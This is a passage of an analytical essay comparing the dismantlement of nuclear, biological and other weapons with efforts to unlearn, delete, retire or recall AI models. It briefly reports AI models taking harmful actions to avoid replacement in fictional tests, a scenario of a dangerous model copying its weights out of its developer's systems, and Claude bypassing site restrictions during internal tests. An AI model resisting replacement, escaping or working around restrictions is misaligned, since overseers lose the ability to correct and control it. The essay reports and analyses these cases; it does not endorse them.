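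Moscow held the launch codes for the nuclear weapons in Ukraine, so Ukraine could not have used them as an immediate deterrent. Högklint thinks Ukraine could have turned the warheads into an independent force, but notes that trying would have made the new state an international pariah and put IMF and World Bank loans at risk. Russia would probably have reacted too. Ukraine might have been safer with a working arsenal, but it would first have had to get through the years it took to build one. The criticism of the memorandum is harder to answer, because Ukraine saw the danger from Russia, asked for a binding guarantee, and gave up the weapons without getting one.

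Libya had no bomb, so it had even less to deter anyone with. If Gaddafi had continued the programme, he might have had a bomb by 2011, or his enemies might have attacked it first.

Critics also tend to choose the cases that ended badly. Of the four states that gave up nuclear weapons on their territory, only Ukraine was later invaded. Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their inherited weapons under agreements similar to Ukraine's, and South Africa dismantled weapons it had built itself. Four cases are too few to calculate a risk, and a government next to a hostile nuclear power has good reason to pay more attention to Ukraine than to South Africa.

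Other governments may still conclude that they need nuclear protection. By March 2026 Finland was planning to lift its ban on hosting nuclear weapons, and Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk had suggested that Poland might consider getting nuclear weapons of its own, according to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University. It cites research that security guarantees substantially reduce the chance that a state will seek nuclear weapons, and warns that those guarantees are eroding. Finland's and Poland's choices suggest that Ukraine's demand for a binding guarantee was reasonable, but they are not evidence of regret about dismantling, since neither country has given up a bomb. Russia's war may also lead states to use more force against other countries' nuclear programmes, a danger that Gibbons, Herzog, Wan and colleagues (2023) examined two years before the attacks on Iran.

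### Capabilities taken up again

Some states have resumed work they had stopped or promised to stop. North Korea agreed to declare and disable its nuclear facilities in return for oil, sanctions relief and $25 million in frozen funds, but it had abandoned those commitments by 2009 and revealed a new uranium plant in 2010. Iran exceeded the limits of its 2015 agreement after the United States withdrew from it. Both countries had kept their skilled people and much of their equipment, so they could restart without starting from nothing.

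Landmines are a clearer example of governments reversing a completed dismantlement. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines and requires members to destroy their stockpiles. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave. All five border Russia, and their governments said Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made the threat much greater. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, and all five had left by the end of February 2026.

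Finland and Poland had destroyed their stockpiles under the treaty, and leaving it did not restore them. But mines are simple devices that need no rare material, so a country with an ordinary munitions industry can replace them far more easily than South Africa could replace its HEU. The treaty had been a bigger obstacle to their having mines again than the loss of their stockpiles.

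## Studies of lost knowledge: whether a capability can be forgotten or rebuilt

Many strategists believe that even if a government destroys its nuclear weapons, people will always know how to make more, as with landmines. A group of prominent American scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire and wrote that "the atomic fire cannot be extinguished".

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi disputed this in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They accepted that much of the science is permanently public, but argued that designing and building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, which fades without practice. After perhaps two generations without such work, a state with all the old drawings might still have to reinvent much of the bomb.

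### What weapon designers could not write down

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, thought producing the uranium or plutonium would be the hard part. MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the design laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

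MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer programs left out major pieces of physics, and that a forecast of a bomb's power was "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the test result. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and couldn't. A new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. Estimates of how many good designers the United States had in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

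Their third piece of evidence was the history of later bomb programmes. None of the programmes with well-documented dates finished much faster than the American one had. If written knowledge were enough, a country that obtained another's design should have done so.

| Programme | Years from start to first test | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 4 | A detailed description of the American bomb, from the spy Klaus Fuchs |
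| Britain | 5 | More than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 5 | A few scientists who had worked on bomb materials, but not on design |
| China | About 9 | Soviet training and plant designs, but little on the bomb itself |

The Soviet and British teams both set out to copy the American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, first asked for 70 people and eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his staff had to repeat all of the same calculations and experiments even though they had Fuchs's papers. In 1944 the British planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By 1952 their programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and they had changed the design twice.

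The table overstates the case, because these countries also had to produce their own uranium or plutonium. MacKenzie concedes that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. That uncertainty matters for a country like South Africa, which destroyed its designs but kept its highly enriched uranium. Simple bombs also tolerate more error than the advanced ones most of the interviewees had worked on. The authors could not rule out that a group with stolen material might build a crude weapon without much skill.

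An American experiment supports the same conclusion. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. The laboratory judged their design credible. But the physicists didn't have to build the weapon, and the Soviet and British programmes had most of their trouble at that stage.

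The interviewees also had a motive to stress the importance of their own judgement, because many opposed a ban on nuclear tests and some feared for their jobs. MacKenzie and Spinardi answered that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. Nor did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had the most to gain from claiming that their programs were enough.

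In a more recent case, Iraq had by 1991 bought specialised furnaces, presses and measuring equipment, and had collected the relevant literature and some weapons software. After about fifteen years it still had no finished design, which inspectors blamed on a shortage of skilled people. But an Israeli air raid had also destroyed its reactor in 1981, so lack of skill was only part of the reason.

Even after a complete loss of skill, a new team would start with advantages that the builders of 1942 lacked. It would know that a bomb is possible and which approaches work, so it could avoid many dead ends. Its engineers could also learn some of the necessary skills in the civil nuclear industry. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore compared tacit knowledge to friction, in that having to relearn it would slow rearmament, perhaps enough for intelligence agencies to notice before the work is finished.

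### Fogbank

The United States later tested part of this argument by accident. Fogbank is a secret material in the W76 warhead, which American submarines carry. The government made it in the 1980s, then closed the plant and dismantled all but a small pilot facility. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left.

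The NNSA recognised the risk and planned to build a new plant by March 2005, leave two years for relearning the process, practise meanwhile in the pilot facility, and look for a substitute. It carried out each part late or only partly. The plant opened about a year behind schedule. Funding for the pilot work ran out in 2003 and resumed only the following year. The agency shelved the substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again, although it had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

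In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems;
- $23 million to develop a substitute;
- $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby.

Some accounts count the $23 million twice and arrive at $92 million. Neither figure is the full cost of recovering the process, because the overrun excludes what the agency originally planned to spend on the new plant.

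The NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it said it had to build a new production capacity from scratch and that retirements had made this harder. The Center, which favours arms reductions, blamed bad management rather than a lack of national expertise. GAO's findings support both explanations. Poor management accounts for much of the delay, but the agency would not have needed two years to relearn a process it still knew.

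Los Alamos later explained the failure in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The new team had purified an ingredient more thoroughly than the original workers did, which removed an impurity that the finished material depended on. The original workers had never recorded the impurity's role because they didn't know about it, so better archives would not have solved the problem.

The agency was making good Fogbank by spring 2008, about two years after the new plant opened. It had legal authority, a surviving pilot plant and a budget in the billions. A state working in secret would have fewer of these advantages and might take much longer.

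### Biological weapons and degrees of irreversibility

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and found that a lack of skill was a serious obstacle to making biological weapons too. These weapons seem easier to rebuild because microbes reproduce and ordinary laboratories have much of the equipment, but living agents vary from batch to batch, and small differences in handling can ruin them. The Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk received experienced staff and written procedures for an anthrax weapon, and still took years to produce it.

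She also found that organisation mattered as much as individual talent. Secrecy keeps specialists apart, so they cannot correct each other's mistakes. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists but failed to make a working anthrax weapon. Her findings suggest that Nixon's decision removed more of the American weapons capability than one might assume from the research that continued at Fort Detrick. Defensive work preserved knowledge of the microbes, but it gave nobody practice in mass production or in filling weapons.

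Researchers studying irreversible nuclear disarmament have adopted this view that people must keep working to maintain a weapons programme. Since total irreversibility is unattainable, Ritchie borrows the goal of "adequate irreversibility", which means making rearmament harder without claiming to rule it out. Having nuclear power stations or nuclear submarines would make it easier for a country to rearm, so he argues that the most irreversible forms of disarmament should include limits on civil nuclear technology, though he does not claim that disarmament has to go that far.

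Dismantlement can therefore be worthwhile even when rebuilding remains possible. Other governments have time to detect and respond to a rebuilding effort that takes five years and thousands of workers, but they may have none if it takes a few weeks in an ordinary building.

### Removing knowledge from an AI model

Model weights do not fade with disuse as human skill does. A company could store the file for twenty years, then run it on suitable hardware, and the model would have the same abilities as before. Removing a capability from a model that stays in use therefore requires changing its weights, a process researchers call unlearning.

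In a typical method, developers collect one set of texts about the dangerous subject and another about everything the model should still know. They then train the model further, adjusting its weights so that it does badly on the first set and as well as before on the second. Some methods penalise correct answers about the dangerous subject, while others scramble the model's internal signals when it processes dangerous text.

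A common test is the WMDP benchmark, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. Li, Pan, Gopal and colleagues (2024), who introduced the benchmark in *The WMDP Benchmark*, applied a scrambling method to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. The model's score fell from 64 to 31 percent on the biology questions, but only from 58 to 57 percent on a broad test of general knowledge.

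A low score after unlearning can mean that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer expresses it. To distinguish the two, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts targeted for unlearning, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first group (*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, 2024). The models recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on the second group, so most of the information had still been in the weights.

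Later work confirmed the weakness and looked for sturdier methods.

| Study | What the researchers tried | Resistance to further training |
|---|---|---|
| Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues (2025), *Model Tampering Attacks* | Eight unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model | Could be undone within 16 training steps |
| Lee and colleagues (2025), *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* | Unlearning, then training a partly randomised copy on the model's outputs | On simple language and arithmetic tasks, matched a model that had never seen the data |
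| Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Data Filtering* | Steering biology knowledge into separate weights during training, then deleting those weights, in a 254-million-parameter model | Took seven times as many steps to undo as standard unlearning |
| O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), *Deep Ignorance* | Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models | Withstood 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text |

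The best results came from models that had never learned the material, or from methods that rebuilt much of the network. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering the training data did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. Filtering has a serious gap, however, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. A more capable model might also work out some missing facts from general science. All the models in the table are far smaller than frontier systems, so the results are weak evidence about either danger at frontier scale.

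Filtering also comes too late for a model that already exists. Its owner would have to train a replacement from scratch, at roughly the original cost. Lee and colleagues' method reduces this burden somewhat, since it used 60 to 80 percent of the computing needed for full retraining. Ordinary unlearning takes much less computing, but it does too little to count as dismantlement if outsiders can obtain and retrain the weights. It is more useful when a company keeps the weights secure and customers can only send requests.

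### Rebuilding a deleted model

Even if an owner deletes every copy of a model, which would be hard to prove, the written methods, training data and staff may remain. If the owner also keeps its chips, it can train a similar model in weeks or months.

Outsiders who don't have a model's weights must train their own. In 2020 OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a paper but did not publish the weights. Two years later researchers at Meta released a model of the same size that performed about as well on most tests. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts during two months of training. Tacit knowledge clearly mattered, as it had for the Soviet and British bomb makers. But Meta then published the team's logbook, so the next group could learn from its difficulties.

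Skilled people also take such knowledge with them when they change jobs. Several leading members of the GPT-3 team left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Deleting GPT-3 would not have prevented their company from releasing a competing model, which it had done by March 2023.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can shorten the work further. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compared two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model's reasoning. The model solved 47 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition after learning by trial and error, and 73 percent after learning from written solutions by DeepSeek's much larger R1 model. Deleting the original model prevents anyone from collecting new outputs, but saved outputs and models already trained on them remain. In 2023, researchers at Stanford trained a model called Alpaca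 on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. OpenAI shut its model down in January 2024, but the examples remained available. Distilled models do not always gain all of the original model's abilities, and early ones often copied its style better than its knowledge.

Training also becomes more efficient over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) studied models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Performance here means how well a model predicts text, which is only a rough guide to any particular dangerous skill. The pace may have risen since, as AI has taken over more of the research.

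This estimate gives a rough idea of how much time deletion buys. If a rival has less computing power than the original developer used, it must wait until better methods close the gap:

waiting time = halving time × log₂(original computing ÷ rival's computing)

| Rival's computing, compared with the original | Wait if the need halves every 8 months | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The same | None | None |
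| Half | 8 months | 5–14 months |
| One tenth | 27 months | 17–47 months |
| One hundredth | 53 months | 33–93 months |

The rival would then need weeks or months for the training itself. It would wait less if it could also buy more chips. A rival that started with a tenth of the original computing power and doubled it every year would wait about 16 months instead of 27. It would wait longer if researchers stopped publishing better methods.

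The price of using a finished model falls much faster than this. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year, including savings from smaller models and cheaper chips. Someone who mistook this for the fall in training costs would conclude that a tenfold gap closes in 11 months.

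Competitors may not have to wait at all, because many are already training their own models. Open-weight models also follow the best closed ones closely enough that if one company deleted its leading model and nobody else slowed down, the public could probably download a comparable model within about a year.

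## Withdrawn AI systems: what companies and regulators have removed so far

No AI company has announced that it destroyed a frontier model because of what the model could do. But companies have switched off weaker systems and retired older language models, and an American regulator has made several firms delete models. In these cases, as with frontier AI, the capability was software and data that the owner could copy.

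### Face recognition at Facebook

Until late 2021, Facebook's software could name people in photos that other users uploaded. It calculated a template, a numerical description of a face, for everyone who had opted in, and compared new photos with the stored templates. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. In November 2021, Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion templates (Pesenti, 2021, *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition*).

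Pesenti, Meta's vice president for AI, cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. He did not mention lawsuits, but Facebook had recently agreed to pay $650 million to settle one over face recognition, according to JURIST's *Facebook shuts down facial recognition program following $650M settlement* (2021). The shutdown hurt some blind users, because Facebook's automatic photo descriptions stopped identifying people by name, which they had done in about 4 percent of photos. Meta lost little, because it earned its money from advertising and did not need the feature.

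Meta deleted the templates but kept the software that produced them. Techdirt's *Surprising, But Important* quotes a *New York Times* report that the company would keep the algorithm, called DeepFace, and had not ruled out using it in future products. Users' photos also stayed on Facebook, so Meta could calculate new templates from them. It had destroyed only part of the materials, one of the six layers of a capability. It announced no outside check that the templates were gone.

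Meta brought the technology back in October 2024, testing it against advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces. Meta's *Testing New Ways to Combat Scams and Help Restore Access to* (2024) describes how the software compares a face in a suspicious advertisement with the celebrity's profile pictures. It also compares a "video selfie" from someone locked out of an account with that person's profile pictures. Meta says it deletes the facial data after each comparison. In March 2025 it extended these uses to Britain, the European Union and South Korea after talks with regulators, and by September the celebrity protection covered nearly 500,000 public figures.

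Meta had left room for these tests in 2021, when Pesenti said it would keep working on face recognition for unlocking accounts and preventing fraud, and would give up only the broad identification of people in photos. The company went ahead with the tests even though it had agreed three months earlier, in July 2024, to pay Texas $1.4 billion over its collection of biometric data, according to Axios' *Meta's new facial recognition helps recover accounts, spot fake ads* (2024).

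Meta's work on smart glasses comes much closer to the face recognition it gave up in 2021. In mid-2026, researchers found unreleased code in the glasses' phone app that could turn a stranger's face into a biometric signature and identify the person. EFF, an American digital rights group, confirmed the finding by examining the app's code. After *WIRED* reported it, Meta released an update on 5 June that appeared to remove the code. In July, however, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said the company was still exploring face recognition for the glasses, partly to help people with impaired vision (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). Blind users had also lost the most from the 2021 shutdown.

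Outsiders could check the glasses app because Meta had sent its code to millions of phones. They had no such access to the templates, which were on Meta's own computers, just as closed frontier models are on their developers' computers. Even with the app, outsiders could see only what Meta had removed from phones, and Meta may well have kept the same code internally.

### Orders to delete models

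The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than Meta did and required companies to delete models as well as data. It first did so in 2019, in an order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misled Facebook users about how it would use their information. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* quotes the order, which covered "any algorithms or equations" derived from the data. The company had already gone out of business, so the order had little effect on it.

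Everalbum was still operating. It ran a photo storage app called Ever and, according to the FTC, developed face recognition from users' photos without proper consent. It agreed to a settlement without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC made the order final on 6 May 2021, according to DisputeSoft's *FTC Orders Everalbum to Destroy Illegally Obtained Facial Recognition Algorithms*. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company these deadlines:

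- 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts;
- 90 days to delete the face templates of users who had not expressly agreed to them;
- 90 days to delete every model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users.

The last requirement is broad. It applies even if Everalbum also used other data to train the model, and its wording might cover a second model distilled from the first.

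As proof of each deletion, the company had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to file a compliance report after a year. The FTC can demand further records within ten days, interview anyone at the company who agrees to talk, and have its staff pose as customers. The order lasts at least 20 years. But it does not require an outside party to search the company's computers for copies.

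A false statement could send the person who signed it to prison, and a disgruntled employee could expose it. These risks provide more assurance than the public got from Meta in 2021, but much less than the IAEA had in South Africa, where inspectors could compare the declared uranium with years of plant records. Deleted software leaves no material to measure, and a company that keeps one hidden copy still has the whole model.

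The FTC was trying to stop Everalbum from profiting from data it should not have used, and did not object to face recognition itself. Under the order, the company may train new face recognition models on users' photos if it first explains the purpose and gets their consent. Rohit Chopra, an FTC commissioner, called the deletion requirement an "important course correction", according to JOLT Digest. In earlier cases, Google paid $170 million and Facebook paid $5 billion, but both kept the algorithms they had built or improved with the data.

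Large companies might not suffer much from losing a model. LexBlog argues that they could collect new data and rebuild in days or weeks. That is plausible for the fairly small models in these early cases, but a frontier model would take longer and cost far more to replace.

The FTC has used the remedy several times since. In 2022 it settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected information from children without their parents' consent. WW had to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. The 2023 settlement with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, concerned harm caused by the technology itself. Rite Aid's face recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and staff had followed or confronted some of them. Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, tell outside firms to do the same, and stop using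 face recognition for surveillance for five years. In both settlements, the company itself had to confirm the deletion in writing.

Rite Aid comes closest of these cases to both dismantling a capability and renouncing it, because the order also restricted what the company could do next. But Rite Aid had stopped using the system in 2020, three years before the settlement. It had also bought the technology from vendors, which remained free to sell it to other shops.

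### Retired language models

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many paying customers had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. OpenAI (2026) explained that these customers preferred the model's warmth and conversational style, and needed more time to move creative work to its successors.

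OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, and this time it did not reverse the decision. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models offered more control over tone. The percentage understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying customers. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1 percent was probably hundreds of thousands of people.

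The second removal was also partial. Business and university customers could keep using GPT-4o inside customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* adds that access did not change through the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Retirement had become a routine part of selling language models. OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March, six weeks after crediting it with improvements that made GPT-4o easier to give up.

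Companies retire models mostly for financial reasons. Each model a company offers needs its own share of chips, and Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) estimates that the cost and complexity of keeping models available rise roughly in proportion to their number. Retiring a model frees its chips to run a successor, which is usually more capable. The other layers of the capability stay in place, because the company still has the weights, the training data, the code and the staff.

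Retiring a model therefore means withdrawing it from service. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in a day, which is a fair measure of how reversible retirement is. By comparison, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected in 1969 that reopening the biological weapons plant at Pine Bluff would take two to three years.

Anthropic has promised to keep its retired models recoverable. In November 2025 it undertook to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its stated aim was to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". It gave four reasons:

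1. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other recourse. Anthropic hopes that a gentler form of retirement will make such behaviour less likely.
2. Some users value a particular model even after a better one appears.
3. Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
4. Models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

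The research argument is the strongest of these. After South Africa burned its weapon records and the IAEA lost its own files, nobody could recheck the inspectors' findings. A stored model can be run again if someone later suspects it behaved in ways its developers missed. The first reason has no equivalent in the history of weapons, since a bomb does not react to plans for its disposal. It also poses a problem for anyone who wants to dismantle dangerous AI, because the models most likely to resist deletion may be the ones their owners have most reason to delete.

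Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. It was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, which includes an interview with the model about its preferences. In this case, retirement meant little more than removal from the standard range. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, every paying customer of its chatbot could still use the model, and developers could apply for access.

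In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Anthropic's promise to keep model weights is a mistake. He imagines that the company discovers it has built a very dangerous model and has to shut it down at once. If Anthropic kept the weights, an outsider could steal them, or the model itself or a related one could copy them out of the company's systems. He concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in such a case, and should not have made a promise it might need to break. One reader replied in a comment that the company could keep the weights offline and isolated, as laboratories keep the last samples of smallpox.

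Offline storage would address most of the worry about a model escaping, but only part of the worry about theft. Smallpox is not a very comforting comparison, because one of the two laboratories that officially hold the virus, Vector in Siberia, belonged to Biopreparat when the Soviet Union was secretly making biological weapons. An exception for models that are too dangerous to keep would address Häggström's objection with little harm to the research that Anthropic wants to protect.

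### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union can now require a company to take a general-purpose AI model off the market. The relevant rules of its AI Act have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission's AI Office is meant to use its powers in order of severity, first demanding documents and information, then evaluating the model, and finally requesting changes.

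The last of these comes from Article 93 of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the Union. The clause on withdrawal and recall doesn't include this condition, but the general requirement that a request be necessary and appropriate still applies. The AI Office can first open a dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any resulting commitments binding.

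Although the Act uses the word "requests", companies have good reason to comply. Wilson Sonsini (2026), an American law firm, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Even a recall would fall well short of dismantlement. As the Act defines the terms for AI systems in general, withdrawal stops further supply, and recall returns a system to its provider or disables it for existing users. Neither requires the provider to delete the weights. A company could comply and still sell the model in other countries or use it to develop the next one. If it had published the weights, a recall could not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The American bill from Sanders and Casar would go further by providing for the destruction of superintelligent systems.

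The AI Office has started cautiously. In its guidance, the European Commission prefers to begin with technical talks with companies and to use formal powers where talks are not enough. The first reported use of those powers removed no AI systems, since it was a set of requests to AI laboratories for information about their security, according to Nemko Digital, a certification firm.

European lawmakers have also banned one narrow capability outright. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) links the subject to Grok, the AI tool on the social network X. The Commission opened an investigation of X in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images appeared there. The ban is too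 recent to show how companies will respond. Blocking the requests would be much easier than changing the model, but the ability would remain in the weights, and anyone who got around the block could still use it.

### Internet access in Anthropic's tests

In October 2026 Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations because, it reported, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes Claude submitting real forms and working around restrictions on sites.

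The suspension cut off tests from the live internet but did not change the model. Customers could still use Claude on the web, and Anthropic's engineers could restore the connection for tests whenever they chose. No outside body ordered or checked the change. However, the company clearly acted for safety, and it accepted tests that were less like customers' use of the model.

### The cases compared

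| Case | Who decided, and why | What went | Who checked | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook face recognition, 2021 | Meta, citing public concern and unclear rules | Templates and the feature | Nobody outside Meta | Yes, for narrower uses, from 2024 |
| Everalbum, 2021 | FTC settlement over misuse of photos | Models, templates and some photos | The company swore to it; the FTC could ask for records | The order allows new models with consent |
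| WW, 2022 | FTC settlement over children's data | Data and algorithms | The company confirmed it in writing | No known return |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | FTC settlement over false accusations | Images and algorithms | The company confirmed it in writing | Five-year ban on surveillance use |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025–26 | OpenAI, to concentrate on newer models | Access through ChatGPT | Users could see it was gone | Yes, within a day; OpenAI removed it again in 2026 |
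| Claude Opus 3, 2026 | Anthropic, because of running costs | Its place in the standard range | Users could see the change | It never fully left |
| Meta's smart-glasses code, 2026 | Meta, after press reports | Unreleased code in a phone app | EFF examined the app | Meta was still exploring the idea in July |
| Internet access in Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Anthropic, after incidents | A connection | Nobody outside Anthropic | No known return |

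When owners chose to remove a system themselves, they gave up data, code, access or a connection but kept the underlying model. Companies deleted models only in the three cases involving a regulator, the FTC, and even then the proof of deletion came mainly from the company. None of the eight removals dispersed a skilled team or closed a data centre.

There are only eight cases. Companies chose five of the removals freely, and the other three were settlements with firms far from the frontier of AI. Companies also decide which removals to announce, so a laboratory that quietly deleted a dangerous model before release would not appear in the table, nor would one that promised to delete a model but kept a copy. The owners gave up little that they still needed. Meta made its money elsewhere, and OpenAI and Anthropic had better models to sell than the ones they retired.

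## Arguments from history to frontier AI: what carries over and what does not

AI companies have mostly withdrawn models when they had something better to offer, and governments gave up weapons in similar circumstances. This suggests that some lessons from those cases apply to AI. But frontier AI differs from the earlier capabilities in who owns it, how much money it makes and how easily it spreads.

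### Seven features compared

| Feature | Historical cases | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute for the owner | Nixon kept nuclear and chemical weapons; South Africa's main threat had receded | Plenty for any single model, none for frontier AI as a whole |
| Number of holders | One government controlled each programme | Several American companies, with Chinese developers months behind |
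| Civilian profit | Little, apart from South Africa's HEU | The companies' main business |
| Scarce physical material | HEU for bombs, none for germs | Advanced chips, both to train models and to run them |
| Ease of copying | Engineers had to build each bomb; microbes multiply from a sample | Anyone with the file can copy it perfectly |
| Speed of rebuilding | Two to three years to reopen Pine Bluff, by the Joint Chiefs' estimate | A day or less from a surviving copy; weeks or months if the owner must retrain |
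| Visibility to inspectors | Large plants, and uranium that inspectors could weigh | Large data centres, but files that fit on a small drive |

Profit may matter most to an owner deciding what to destroy. South Africa could destroy its bomb mechanisms and keep the highly enriched uranium, which had commercial value. An AI company could not make the same separation, because its model weights are both the dangerous part and the part that earns money.

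How much one owner can achieve by giving up a capability alone depends on how many others have it. When South Africa dismantled its bombs, no nuclear-armed country remained in Africa. If one AI company deleted its best model, however, its customers could move to a competitor. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the best Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones.

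Chips are the nearest equivalent of highly enriched uranium, because they are scarce and few companies can make them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) draws on work by Sastry and colleagues to describe the limits of this comparison. Chips emit no radiation, so inspectors would find them harder to detect than uranium. Releasing trained weights also has no direct nuclear parallel, and could undermine controls on hardware. Biological weapons are a closer match for the weights, since a small sample is enough to grow more. They are also a worrying precedent, because the Soviet Union hid dozens of sites and the CIA lost track of its own toxin.

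### How much restraint the record shows

People who think governments can restrain AI point out that forecasters wrongly expected dozens of states to acquire nuclear weapons, and that scientists avoided geoengineering research for years. If Maas is right that historians overlook abandoned technologies, there are more such cases than we know of. Anyone who calls AI unstoppable therefore has to explain why it differs from other technologies that once looked inevitable.

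Most of the states that held back from nuclear weapons never had a bomb to give up, whereas companies already sell frontier models. The nuclear record is therefore more encouraging about holding back models that nobody has trained yet than about withdrawing models that companies already use.

Sceptics argue that states gave up only what they no longer needed. The four best-documented cases support them, because each owner had little use for what it gave up. AI companies, by contrast, depend on their models for income and increasingly for research, so a company that deleted its best model would lose a product and slow its work on the next one. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR,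 a non-profit that tests AI models, attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

An owner's needs can change, as South Africa's did under de Klerk, and a treaty can make a system less valuable, as the ABM Treaty did to Safeguard. A treaty that bound competitors, or a law that made AI companies pay for the harm their models caused, could make a dangerous model less valuable to its owner.

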